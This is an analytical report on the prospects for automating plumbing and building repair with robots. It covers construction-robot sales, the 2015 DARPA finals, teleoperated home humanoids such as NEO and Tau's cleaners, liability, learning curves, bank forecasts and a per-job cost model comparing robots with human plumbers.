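The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, counts sales of professional service robots, which do commercial work such as moving goods or cleaning floors. It counts industrial, medical and consumer robots separately. Its latest results, published in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), show that companies sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,500 for transport and logistics. Cleaning robots came third, after hospitality robots. The announcement has no figures for construction or for inspection and maintenance, so the best numbers for those are from the previous year's report, IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025).

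| Type of robot | Sold in 2024 |
|---|---|
| All professional service robots | More than 199,000 |
| Transport and logistics | More than half of the total |
| Cleaning | More than 25,000 |
| Inspection and maintenance | Close to 2,800 |
| Construction and demolition | Fewer than 3,128 |

The last figure is an inference, because the IFR calls construction a niche market and says only that sales grew by 16%. Construction was not among the five largest groups, and the fifth largest (search, rescue and security) had sales of 3,128 robots. Construction and demolition robots therefore made up less than 1.6% of the total.

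The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) reported that sales of inspection and maintenance robots grew by 2,476% in 2024, which would mean that companies sold only about 110 the year before. The increase more likely reflects a change in which companies answered the survey than a boom in sales. The IFR strongly discourages comparing its reports from different years, because its sample changes and it doesn't scale the numbers up to the whole industry.

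Unit sales also understate the importance of construction robots, since one drilling robot can do the work of several people and a rental company can send it to many sites. Even so, companies sold at least eight cleaning robots, mostly for floors, for every construction or demolition robot. Cleaning floors is an easier job, and a robot can do it in the same building every night.

The IFR counted about 7,000 sales of full-size humanoid robots in 2025. It says most of their current uses are still specialised and often need teleoperation.

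### Machines that did not pay

Large Japanese builders such as Obayashi and Shimizu developed construction robots in the 1980s because they were running short of workers. Few came into common use. Many took so long to transport and set up that they saved little labour, and the shortage eased when Japan's building boom ended.

South Korea later tried to automate the construction of a whole steel frame. *Comparative Performance Analysis of Robot-based Automated Construction System* (Lee, 2015) reports that the system raised productivity by about 9.5% in a full-scale test but cost about six times as much as the usual method.

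More recent machines have done better, but not uniformly. Estimates made around 2022 for ten construction robots on 12 projects put the cost below that of the ordinary method in six cases and above it in four. Half of the robots sped up the work by a factor of 1.4 or less.

Disappointing results often have mundane causes. A self-driving loader for a block of flats in Lima would have run at 11 kilometres an hour for safety, when drivers usually go at 20, and would still have needed its own operator. A robot that ties steel reinforcing bars needs a flat deck of at least 900 square metres and up to four hours of setting up. Obayashi's newer robot carriers move materials around a building on pallets, but pipes and ducts are awkward to carry because they don't fit on a standard pallet. Each of these robots could do its own task, but the conditions and work around that task caused problems.

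### One step at a time, or one robot for the rest

Machines like these might make it possible to automate the trades without first building a dexterous robot hand. Engineers could automate one step at a time, starting with the most repetitive, until little was left for people. Epoch AI notes that most robots on building sites already automate single steps, and that even doing this fully would be major progress in an industry whose productivity has barely grown in decades. It also argues that a machine built for one task will beat a general-purpose robot that has learned only that task and can't transfer the skill.

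Specialised machines can also change the job instead of copying the worker. Engineers found a way to repair gas main joints without most of the digging, rather than building a robot to dig and repair as a person would. A forecaster who estimates when a robot will manage each of a plumber's current tasks will miss changes like this.

The difficulty is arithmetic. If machines take over a share *s* of a trade's hours and need no attention, each worker's output grows by a factor of

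$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

Ceiling drilling takes up roughly 2% of the hours, so a machine that does it would barely raise a plumber's output. To double that output, machines would have to take over half of the hours, which would require 25 machines if each took over 2%. Each would have to be transported, set up and run by someone who knows how to use it. A large building site might have room for several, but a plumber's van would not. Repair jobs suit these machines least, because they consist of many different steps that the plumber does only once or twice before driving to the next house.

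For that reason, the record looks encouraging for new construction but offers little support for automating repairs with specialised machines. Robots have worked in sewers for decades, yet plumbers still change traps by hand. The remaining steps are too varied for specialised machines, which shows that these steps are hard. They would also be hard for a general-purpose robot, so the limits of specialised machines are not evidence in favour of general-purpose ones.

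People who work with building-site robots mostly expect both single-task machines and humanoids to be used. Zimmerman (2026), in *Humanoids on the Jobsite*, expects single-task machines to lead for now and humanoids to be widely used in construction in about five years. He lists battery life, durability and dexterity as unsolved problems but doesn't explain how he arrived at the five-year estimate.

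Zinova, a start-up in San Jose, offers a compromise between the two designs. Because most power tools have a pistol grip and a trigger, it made a simple clamp that holds an ordinary drill, saw or nail gun and pulls the trigger. *Construction Robots Just Took A Giant Leap Forward* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the clamp also has a sensor for force, twisting and vibration. In the company's video, a robot builds a small concrete wall panel by tacking wood, drilling, placing steel bars and smoothing the concrete. This is only a demonstration, and working on a panel lying flat in the open is very different from working inside a kitchen cupboard. But one machine does several steps without the delicate fingers that have given Tesla so much trouble.

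Automating the operator's job may bring a gain sooner. The Jaibot can already drill, but a person has to drive it from one area to the next. Epoch AI considers navigation the most mature part of robotics, with robots already delivering food in several cities and inspecting remote infrastructure. People would still have to hang the pipes, but if a drilling robot could move around a site safely on its own, one operator could oversee several, and smaller jobs that are unprofitable today might become profitable.

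## General-purpose robots in homes and other buildings

General-purpose robots have a much shorter working record than drilling machines and sewer crawlers, and human operators have controlled them for most of it. The closest thing to a public test of their repair skills was the DARPA Robotics Challenge finals in June 2015.

### The 2015 DARPA finals

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, set up the contest after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, when radiation kept workers away from valves they needed to reach. The first task list, from 2012, included closing a valve near a leaking pipe and replacing a part such as a cooling pump. The finals were easier. No robot had to replace a pump, and according to Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*, only one of the eight proposed tasks was kept unchanged.

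The remaining tasks still had a lot in common with building work. The robots had to open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a power tool, climb stairs and do a surprise task each day. *RoboSimian Drives, Walks and Drills in Robotics Finals*, from JPL, the NASA laboratory that built one of the robots, mentions throwing a switch on an electrical panel and moving a plug to a socket. Each team had an hour, and its robot ran on onboard power with a badly degraded link to its operators, according to *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015).

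Three of the 23 teams at the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge finals completed all eight tasks, according to The Robot Report. Ten teams scored more than half the points. Only three of 16 teams had done that at the easier 2013 trials, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*, so the field had improved a lot in about 18 months.

The public mostly remembers the DARPA challenge for the robots' falls. NPR's *DARPA Challenge Robots Slowly Move Toward Better Disaster Recovery* (2015) reported dozens of falls in two days. No two-legged robot got up again without help. The only robot that did was CHIMP, a Carnegie Mellon robot that could roll on tracks, according to the CMU Robotics Institute (2015).

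In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own accounts of what went wrong. Operators caused many of the failures. All of the top six teams had a major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task, even though the operators had practised for months. Small differences in equipment also caused problems. The winning team, KAIST from South Korea, had trouble because the drill bit at the finals was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. JPL's robot left a small part of the painted circle on its wall uncut and lost a lot of time going back for it.

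No robot in the finals was fully autonomous or fully teleoperated. An operator typically marked the valve's position in the robot's camera image, and software then worked out the movements. Atkeson and colleagues wrote that nobody could tell a robot to turn valve 204 anticlockwise. Today's vision-language-action models accept instructions like that, so this part of the 2015 results is out of date. The drill bit problem is still relevant, because a plumber's parts differ from house to house by much more than a few millimetres.

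### NEO and its operators

1X, a Norwegian-American company, opened orders for its NEO humanoid robot in October 2025 and promised to deliver the first ones in 2026. NEO is 168 centimetres tall and weighs 30 kilograms. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month.

Fortune (2025) reported that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it that autumn. For a complicated chore, such as cleaning the bathroom, the owner has to let a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset take over. The employee can see whatever the robot does in the house, and 1X records the session to train its AI, according to Open Forum's *The washingbot diaries*.

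NEO has been unreliable even under remote control. In a 2025 article, Scholastic described it struggling with a fridge door when the Wi-Fi was unsteady, and said it might drop a cup even with a technician in control. Plumbers often work in basements or behind boilers, where the signal is likely to be worse than in a kitchen.

In July, Mielnik (2026) still expected 1X's NEO to reach American homes at the end of the year (*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). In late October, the Russian magazine Computerra described the robot as on sale but controlled by an operator. There seems to be no public count of deliveries, so with less than four weeks of 2026 left, an outsider can't tell whether 1X has kept its delivery promise to more than a handful of customers.

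NEO's price may matter less than its reliance on human operators. Epoch AI thinks a robot costing around $20,000 would have a large market if it could fold laundry and clean autonomously more than 90% of the time. NEO costs about that much but does not have that level of autonomy.

GigaAI, a Chinese company, has also started home trials of its SeeLight S1, a wheeled robot with a humanoid upper body. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reports that the first 100 have gone into household testing. One served a breakfast of bread and reheated chicken in under eight minutes, but in a model flat, which is a much easier place to work than a home where people live.

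### Robot cleaners in San Francisco

Tau Robotics, a start-up with fewer than ten staff, sends humanoid robots to clean customers' homes. It opened the service in San Francisco at the end of July 2026, charging selected applicants $30 an hour. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) reports that the pilot was open to 1,000 households and that each robot costs $50,000 to make.

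Alex Koch, Tau's chief executive, told ABC News that current AI can't fully control a humanoid robot, so a person operates it from a central location with help from AI (*San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots*, 2026). By November, his co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl was saying that the robot could vacuum and mop without human help. To make a bed or fold laundry, the operator still performs the motions, and sensors transmit them for the robot to copy. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) found in early December that Tau usually sent two robots to each home, with a person operating each one.

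Customers have had mixed results. One woman who tried the service in the summer thought the robot did a solid job, according to De La Cruz (2026), in *Present-Day Developments*. A reporter from MIT Technology Review, who didn't at first tell Tau they were a journalist, had a worse experience over two visits, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). On the first visit, the robot struggled with the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the operator's equipment. The second visit went better, but the robot knocked things over and left taps dripping.

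The difficulty with those taps is a bad sign for plumbing, because turning off a tap is about the simplest plumbing task and a person was probably controlling the robot. If the problem was that the operator couldn't feel through a 3D-printed claw whether the tap had closed, better AI might not have helped much.

Still, the service has done better than some experts expected. Ken Goldberg, the Berkeley roboticist who described the 100,000-year data gap, told ABC News at the launch that he would be very surprised if the robots could do anything close to a useful job of cleaning a house. The MIT Technology Review reporter found them slow but thorough. Goldberg also warned, correctly, that a person might be controlling the robots remotely. He seems to have underestimated teleoperated robots, but his doubts about autonomous ones seem sound.

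Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by early November, or about two a day. It now charges $60 for a weekly visit by two robots and $100 for a single visit. According to 量子位's *天线宝宝”机器人上门做保洁，200元/小时，纯·人工·智能* (2026), the company plans to start with remotely controlled robots in real homes, then use the data it collects there to automate the work.

A plumbing firm could copy this plan. A plumber wearing a headset could steer a robot through a customer's repair, and the customer's fee would cover part of the cost of collecting data, which depends heavily on the operator's wages. The repair would count as a supervised job even if no AI model could do any of it. Tau has not announced anything like this, although Weinzierl mentioned removing mould as a possible later use.

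At the DARPA Robotics Challenge finals, the robot CHIMP lost contact with its operators while driving and crashed the car, although its makers could easily have programmed it to stop. A remotely controlled plumbing robot that lost its signal would need to at least shut off the water and put down anything hot by itself.

### Inspection robots in plants

General-purpose robots already do a small part of the maintenance in factories and power plants. Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, walks regular routes, photographs gauges, finds overheating machinery with a thermal camera and locates air leaks with an array of microphones. Technicians then repair the faults it finds.

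Spot's inspections are useful evidence about diagnosis. Spot can detect the ultrasound made by escaping air, so it can find some leaks that a person would miss. But it inspects the same equipment repeatedly and can compare today's reading with last week's, while a plumber on a first visit has no earlier readings to compare.

Hotels divide the work in a similar way. Wheeled robots use the lift to deliver towels to guests, but people still repair the showers. No office, hotel or plant appears to have a general-purpose robot that regularly makes repairs without a person controlling it.

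### From demonstration to service

Driverless taxis and robot vacuum cleaners took very different amounts of time to go from a convincing demonstration to service without a person steering them.

| | Demonstration | Unattended service | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaners | 1996: Electrolux shows a prototype on BBC television | 2001: Electrolux starts selling the Trilobite | 5 years |
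| Driverless taxis | 2007: six cars finish DARPA's Urban Challenge, a course with traffic | 2020: Waymo opens driverless rides to the public in Phoenix | 13 years |

Most of the difference probably comes from how much harm a mistake can do. A vacuum cleaner that bumps into a chair can turn around and try again, but a car that hits a pedestrian can kill them. Repair mistakes fall somewhere in between. Few plumbing errors kill anyone, but many do more damage than bumping into a chair, and bad wiring can start a fire.

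The robot vacuum and self-driving car industries also narrowed the job before automating it. Robot vacuums didn't clean stairs, and owners had to pick up loose cables and empty the bin. Waymo began in suburbs that it had mapped in detail and that had wide roads and good weather. The first unattended repair service may be just as narrow. For example, a landlord with 2,000 flats built to one plan might hire a robot that replaces only one model of shut-off valve.

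To forecast a date for repairs from these lags, a forecaster has to choose which event counts as the demonstration. If it is a robot's first autonomous completion of a whole repair, at a hypothetical date of 2027, the vacuum cleaner's lag would put unattended service in 2032 and the taxi's in 2040. If it is the valve task at the 2015 finals, the same lags give 2020, which has already proved wrong, and 2028.

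The taxi's starting date is also debatable. In 1995, a Carnegie Mellon van steered itself for about 98% of a drive across the United States while people worked the pedals. Counting from then, the lag was 25 years. Six years after Waymo opened in Phoenix, human drivers still carry most American taxi passengers, so robots could take a long time to go from doing the first unattended repair to doing most repairs.

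Robot companies can reply that these precedents come from an older kind of engineering. The first Roombas followed simple built-in rules, and Google's early cars relied on detailed maps and a lot of hand-written code. Neither used a general model that other machines could share. Epoch AI reports that such models are now the default for robots that handle objects. It cites a Toyota Research Institute comparison with 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, in which a general model with some extra training matched or beat specialist models on nearly all tasks.

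Tesla's taxis give this reply some support. The company replaced most of its hand-written driving code with a neural network in early 2024, and about two years later it was giving paid rides without a safety driver. However, Tesla already had years of recordings from its customers' cars, and nobody has comparable recordings of repair work.

Waymo's expansion also suggests that progress can speed up after a slow start. Waymo took nearly four years to go from opening in Phoenix to opening to everyone in San Francisco, then added Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta within about a year. A repair robot that worked well in one city could spread faster than the original 13 years would suggest.

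A general model may shorten the time a robot needs to learn a repair, but the company still needs thousands of real jobs to find out how often the robot floods a kitchen. Self-driving cars could already drive in traffic in 2007, and developers spent much of the next 13 years on rare, dangerous situations and on proving that the cars could handle them. Epoch AI also notes that robots still need task-specific training data for the hardest tasks and aren't reliable enough at them for wide commercial use.

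Some robot sellers are also cautious. In August 2026, the head of a company famous for its backflipping robots said that robots' "ChatGPT moment" was still years away, Fortune reported, even though the company's shares had risen 460%. Shared models are a good reason to expect a lag shorter than the taxi's 13 years, but a weaker reason to expect one as short as the vacuum cleaner's five, because a vacuum cleaner can't do much harm.

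### A robot that falls when the power goes off

Most industrial machines have an emergency stop that cuts the power. When a factory arm loses power, brakes lock its joints and hold it in place. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power can make it fall onto the person who pressed the button.

A rough calculation shows how hard it could land. If the robot topples like a stiff, uniform rod of length *L* that pivots at its feet, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, its head hits the floor at a speed of

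$$v = \sqrt{3gL}$$

For a robot of NEO's height, that is about 7 metres a second, or 25 kilometres an hour. If it weighs 30 kilograms, as NEO does, the fall releases about 250 joules, as much as a 25-kilogram bag of cement dropped from a metre. A 60-kilogram robot of the same height would release twice as much. A real robot would usually bend at the knees and land more slowly, but the fall could be more dangerous if it were holding a saw.

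Designers can reduce the danger by making the robot light and soft, putting it on wheels, or having it kneel before the motors switch off. Atkeson and colleagues programmed their robot to freeze when it detected that it was losing its balance, which gave the operator time to save it from several falls. Freezing needs working motors, though, so it doesn't help when the battery fails. Work under a sink is less risky in this respect because the robot would already be close to the floor, while work on a ladder is much riskier.

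The standards body ISO is writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively, whether they use legs or wheels. It was still a working draft in 2025, and ISO allows its committees up to three years for a new standard, so it could be published as late as 2028. It is meant for workplaces, where an employer can train the staff and keep visitors out. ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots, covers homes, but it dates from 2014, long before anyone sold full-size walking humanoids to households.

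### Who pays for a flood or a fire

If a plumber leaves a joint loose and the kitchen floods, the customer claims against the plumbing firm, and the firm's insurer usually pays. If a robot does the repair, there are more possible defendants. The most obvious is the company that sold the repair, since the customer has a contract with it. If a remote operator made the mistake, the operator's employer would normally be responsible. If the robot's hand or software was defective, the customer might have a claim against the manufacturer. A householder who owns the robot and sends it to fix a neighbour's valve could have to pay for the damage personally.

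A new EU directive clarifies the law on defective products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and lets a court presume a defect when the technology is so complex that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving one. That should help a customer whose robot cut into a pipe for reasons nobody can determine. American rules differ by state, and a customer who blames a robot's design would often need an expert witness.

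Blame should in one way be easier to settle with a robot than with a plumber, because the robot's cameras and motors produce a record of the job. An investigator could check weeks later how far it turned a nut. But the company would hold that record, and customers may not want the inside of their homes filmed.

Trade licensing is a further obstacle, because in many places a licensed person has to do the work or take responsibility for it.

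Insurance could delay unattended service even where the law allows it. The historian Emily Kate Genatowski lived with a 60-kilogram humanoid robot for a year. It smashed her crockery, and no company would insure it, according to Alvy (2026), in *Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones prácticas»*. Insurers set prices from past claims, and there are hardly any for robots. A repair robot that caused a flood once in every 1,000 jobs would have an 82% chance of getting through its first 200 jobs, about as many as Tau's cleanings by November, without a flood. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 jobs in a row without a flood, and it would have to start counting again after any major change to the robot's software.

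## What a robot costs per hour of work

A firm that could insure its repair robots would still need their work to cost less than a plumber's. Most published forecasts cover the robot's price, which is falling. That price is only part of the cost of a repair, and a small part if the robot needs a lot of supervision.

### List prices, build costs and targets

Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) gives the makers' prices in late 2026, before tax, shipping and import duty.

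| Robot | List price |
|---|---|
| Unitree R1 Air | From $4,900 |
| Unitree G1 | $13,500 |
| 1X NEO | $20,000, or $499 a month |
| AgiBot X2 Neo | $25,600 |
| Unitree H2 | $29,900 |
| AgiBot A2 Lite | $44,560 |
| Agility Robotics Digit | About $200,000, according to listing documents |
| Figure 03, Tesla Optimus, UBTech Walker S2 | None published |

The most expensive robot in the table costs about 40 times as much as the cheapest. The small, cheap ones mostly go to laboratories, schools and shows, while Digit moves boxes in warehouses for paying customers. Nobody knows which of these prices is closest to that of a robot plumber, because there are no repairs by robots to judge from.

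Companies rarely publish what a robot costs them to build, but the accounts of Unitree, a Chinese maker that went public in 2026, allow a rough estimate. Its humanoids sold for an average of 593,400 yuan (about $85,000) in 2023. The average fell to 167,600 yuan (about $25,000) in the first nine months of 2025, according to KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree’s high gross margins?* Hernández Dalas (2026) pointed out in *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business, but the humanoid case is still early* that the company's overall gross margin rose while its prices fell, and took this as a sign of a real cost advantage.

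The margin on humanoids alone, however, fell from 88% in 2023 to 63% in 2025, while the margin on Unitree's four-legged robots rose (郑, 2026, *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*). Combining these margins with the average prices gives a build cost of about 73,000 yuan per humanoid in 2023 and 62,000 yuan (about $9,000) in 2025. The price fell by 72% but the build cost fell by only about 16%, so nearly all of the price cut came out of Unitree's margin.

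The 2023 figure is unreliable because Unitree had sold very few humanoids by then. Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports sales of 5,632 from 2023 to 2025, and shipments of more than 5,500 in 2025 alone. Unitree's sales also shifted from mostly the full-size H1 to mostly the smaller G1, which costs less to make, so the cost of building the same robot may have fallen by less than 16%.

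Unitree could still cut its prices a lot without lowering its production costs, and competition may force it to. Its overall gross margin fell by another 5.7 percentage points in the first nine months of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree's First Post-IPO Earnings* (2026).

Tesla has a target build cost for Optimus but no price. Musk told investors in January 2025 that the robot would cost less than $20,000 to build once Tesla was making a million a year. Customers would presumably pay more than that, and Tesla's production is far below that volume.

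### How many robots companies ship

The market-research firm Counterpoint estimates that companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Counts for the first half of the year vary. Counterpoint had more than 22,000, its rival Smart Analytics Global had 19,100, and a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, up 432% on a year earlier, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). The counts probably differ partly because some firms include humanoids on wheels and others don't.

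All of these counts show very fast growth, but little of it involves work like a plumber's. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that entertainment, performance, research and data collection accounted for more than 60% of the robots in the first half of 2026, manufacturing for 13%, and warehousing and logistics for 5%. Smart Analytics Global put industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. The two firms are unlikely to both be right unless "commercial" includes entertainment robots, which it may well do.

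The same firm expects nearly 60,000 shipments and about $1.6 billion in revenue in 2026, or about $27,000 per robot. IDC's figures for 2025 were 18,000 robots and $440 million, according to CGTN's *IDC report* (2026), or about $24,000 each. The figures come from different firms, so the difference doesn't prove that prices rose, but there is no sign that the average buyer paid much less in 2026, even though the cheapest models now cost very little.

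### The learning curve

Forecasters often assume that a product gets cheaper by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, described this pattern in 1936. If *C*(1) is the cost of the first unit, the cost of the *n*th is

$$C(n) = C(1)\, n^{-b}$$

Each doubling of *n* multiplies the cost by 2 to the power of minus *b*. The percentage it takes off is the cost learning rate:

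$$L = 1 - 2^{-b}$$

A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a *b* of about 0.32. After ten doublings, the cost is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of what it was.

Ten doublings of total production become much harder as the total grows. A company that has made one robot completes them when it has made 1,024. The whole industry will have shipped roughly 75,000 humanoids by the end of 2026, so ten more doublings would take it to about 77 million. Reaching a million would take 3.7 doublings, which at a 20% learning rate would cut the cost to 43% of today's. A robot that now costs $20,000 would then cost about $8,700.

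Nobody has a good measurement of the learning rate for humanoids, which is the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. Estimating it from Unitree's prices would count a shrinking margin as learning. The rate may be low, because much of a humanoid is made of parts that other industries already make in huge numbers, such as batteries, cameras and chips. Robot makers would have to buy an enormous number of cameras to double the world's cumulative production.

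### What the banks forecast

In January 2024, Goldman Sachs raised its forecast for the humanoid market by around 2035 from $6 billion a year to $38 billion, or 1.4 million robots. *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024) gives falling costs as one reason. The bank had expected the cost of building a humanoid to fall by 15–20% a year, but it fell by 40%, from $50,000–250,000 to $30,000–150,000. In the bank's base case, more than 250,000 humanoids would ship in 2030, almost all for industrial use.

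Its shorter-term forecast has been fairly accurate so far. Deep News' *Goldman Sachs on "Spring Festival Gala Robots"* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the bank kept its estimates of 51,000 shipments for 2026 and 76,000 for 2027. Counterpoint's count of 38,000 after three quarters is roughly on course for the 2026 estimate. The expectation that industry would buy almost all of the robots looks much less accurate, at least for now.

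Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for humanoid shipments in China in 2026 from 14,000 to 28,000 in January and to 50,000 in June, according to The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its China robot forecast again* (2026). It also raised its 2030 forecast from 262,000 to 446,000, which excludes prototypes and robots that companies make for their own use, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Longport reports that the bank's forecast of $7.5 trillion in annual revenue by 2050 assumes that buyers replace their robots every six years. Results for 2026 will provide little evidence about whether that forecast is right.

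Morgan Stanley has also assumed that the average price will fall by 8% a year and the cost of parts by 11%, according to Shenzhen Daily's *SZ robotics firm makes Morgan Stanley's 'Humanoid 100' list*. These assumptions are fairly cautious. If shipments grow steadily from 50,000 in 2026 to 446,000 in 2030, total production will reach about a million by the end of 2030. Four years of 11% declines would reduce the cost of parts to 63% of its original level, which implies a learning rate of about 12%.

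Bank of America is more optimistic about costs. It estimated that the parts for a typical humanoid would cost about $35,000 at the end of 2025 if most of them came from China, and $13,000–17,000 by 2030–2035, according to Outlook Business' *Humanoid Robots Could Cost Just $13,000 by 2035*. At a 20% learning rate, that drop would take 3.2 to 4.4 doublings of total production from the end of 2025, to very roughly 200,000 to 450,000 robots. On Morgan Stanley's numbers, companies would pass both totals before 2030. The $35,000 estimate already looks high for some models, since Unitree sells its H2 for $29,900, but a robot with hands good enough for repairs could easily need more expensive parts.

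Interact Analysis' *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026) forecasts just over 700,000 shipments and $15 billion in revenue worldwide in 2035. Morgan Stanley expects that much revenue from China alone in 2030.

Since 2024 these banks have mostly had to raise their forecasts, which is a reason to take rapid growth seriously. It is weak evidence about repair work, because all the 2026 shipment forecasts could come true even if none of the robots did repairs.

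### Gears and hands

A learning curve assumes that manufacturers can keep doubling production, but a shortage of gears could prevent that. 克雷西 reports that a million Optimus robots would take six times the world's current output of harmonic reducers. At that rate, current output is enough for only about 167,000 robots a year, even if makers of factory robots, which use the same gears, bought none. The 446,000 robots that Morgan Stanley forecasts for 2030 would need nearly three times current output if each used as many of these gears as Optimus.

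Gear makers can build more factories, but Goldman Sachs noted in 2024 that some robot parts require high-precision grinding machines, which are scarce. Robot makers can also design joints that use other kinds of gear. A shortage is therefore more likely to delay the fall in costs by a few years than to stop it.

A gear shortage could greatly slow the fall in robot costs while it lasts. Actuators, the units that move the joints, make up 40–60% of the cost of parts, according to a McKinsey estimate that Hernández Dalas cites. If they are half of the cost and their price stays the same because gears are scarce, while everything else gets 20% cheaper with each doubling, the robot would still cost 70% of what it does now after four doublings. It would cost 41% if everything got cheaper at that rate.

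Hands are a worse problem because they affect both the robot's price and how long it lasts. A $20,000 robot that works for 4,500 hours costs $4.44 an hour. If it worked 20 hours a day and wore out after a month, which Musk admits is still a risk with Optimus, it would last 600 hours and cost $33 an hour. Replacing only the hands would be cheaper, but if a pair costs $5,000 (an invented price) and lasts 1,000 hours, the hands alone add $5 an hour, more than the rest of the robot. Better durability could therefore reduce the hourly cost more than several doublings of production would.

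### From robot-hours to an hour of a plumber's work

A robot gets less done in an hour than a plumber, so its hourly cost understates the cost of the work. If a robot costs $4.44 an hour and works at a quarter of human speed, near the fast end of Epoch AI's range, it costs about $18 to do what a person does in an hour. At a tenth of human speed, the slow end of the range, it costs about $44.

A person who watches or steers the robot also has to be there for as long as the robot works. At $30 an hour, a remote operator who looks after one robot adds $120 to a job that takes the robot four hours and a plumber one. An operator who looks after ten robots at once adds $12.

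In general, the cost of a job that takes a plumber one hour is

$$c = \frac{1}{s}\left(\frac{P+R}{T} + \frac{w}{k}\right) + V + M + E$$

where *s* is the robot's speed as a fraction of a person's, *P* is its price, *R* is what the firm spends on repairing it over its life, *T* is its working life in hours, *w* is what an operator costs per hour, and *k* is the number of robots per operator. *V* is the cost of getting the robot to the job, *M* is materials and *E* is the average cost of mistakes.

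For comparison, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median wage of both plumbers and electricians in the United States at about $30 an hour in May 2024, and it has probably risen a little since. If payroll taxes and benefits add 40%, a plumber costs the firm $42 an hour. The customer pays much more, typically perhaps $150 an hour, because the price also covers the van, the office, the drive and the hours when nobody calls. Prices vary widely between cities and are higher at night.

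The table below applies this to the replacement of a shut-off valve. It assumes the following:

- The robot costs $20,000, lasts 4,500 hours and works at a quarter of human speed. The firm spends $15,000 on repairs to it.
- The plumber drives for half an hour per job. The robot can't drive, so someone who costs $30 an hour spends half an hour dropping it off and another half-hour collecting it. The van costs $15 either way.
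- One robot job in ten fails harmlessly, and a plumber has to go out and finish it.
- The robot causes $5,000 of water damage once in every 100 jobs, and the plumber once in every 1,000.

All of these are guesses apart from the robot's price and speed, and the point is to see which ones matter.

| Cost of the job | Plumber | Robot with its own operator | Robot sharing an operator with nine others |
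|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber or operator | $42 | $120 | $12 |
| Buying the robot | – | $18 | $18 |
| Repairing the robot | – | $13 | $13 |
| Travel | $36 | $45 | $45 |
| New valve | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Finishing failed jobs | – | $8 | $8 |
| Damage, or insurance against it | $5 | $50 | $50 |
| Total | $103 | $274 | $166 |

When a customer pays $150 for the hour and $20 for the valve, a plumbing firm that sends a human plumber has $67 left for its office, idle hours and profit. It has $4 left if it sends a robot with a shared operator, and loses $104 on each valve if the robot has its own operator.

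In the travel row, the driver spends an hour moving the robot to save an hour of a plumber's work. A driverless van would help only if the robot could climb out with its tools and get to the door by itself.

### Which costs matter most

Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Saving with one operator per robot | Saving with one operator per ten |
|---|---|---|
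| The robot costs half as much to buy and repair | $16 | $16 |
| The robot works twice as fast | $76 | $22 |
| Damage falls to the plumber's rate | $45 | $45 |
| One operator looks after ten robots | $108 | – |

For a robot that starts at $20,000, the purchase price matters least. Even a robot that cost nothing to buy or repair would lose money if it had its own operator, because the job would still cost $243. Building a million robots might cut the price to $8,700, which would save about $10 a job. But Digit, at $200,000, would cost $178 per human-hour over the same working life, and its price would be the main problem.

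Supervision affects the cost most as long as every robot needs its own operator, and speed matters mainly because a slow robot takes up more of the operator's time. Hiring operators in a country where they cost $8 an hour would bring the $120 down to $32. This might work for cleaning, but it is harder in a trade where the law requires a licensed person to do or supervise the work, and that person may cost more than $30 an hour.

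One operator can serve ten robots only if they seldom get stuck. If each robot needs help 10% of the time, at independent moments, together they take up all of the operator's time on average, and two or more need help at once about 26% of the time. If each needs help 3% of the time, that happens less than 4% of the time. Delays matter more in plumbing than in folding towels, because a leaking pipe might do damage while the robot holding it waits for help. Existing robots need far more supervision than this. The home-cleaning robots in San Francisco still have an operator each, and Canvas's drywall robot needs attention 30% of the time, so one person could look after at most three.

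Once robots can share operators, mistakes become the largest cost that the firm can substantially reduce. Causing $5,000 of damage once in 100 jobs costs an average of $50 a job, more than the robot and the operator together. Electrical mistakes are rarer but can be much more expensive. One $200,000 fire in every 4,000 jobs would also cost an average of $50 a job.

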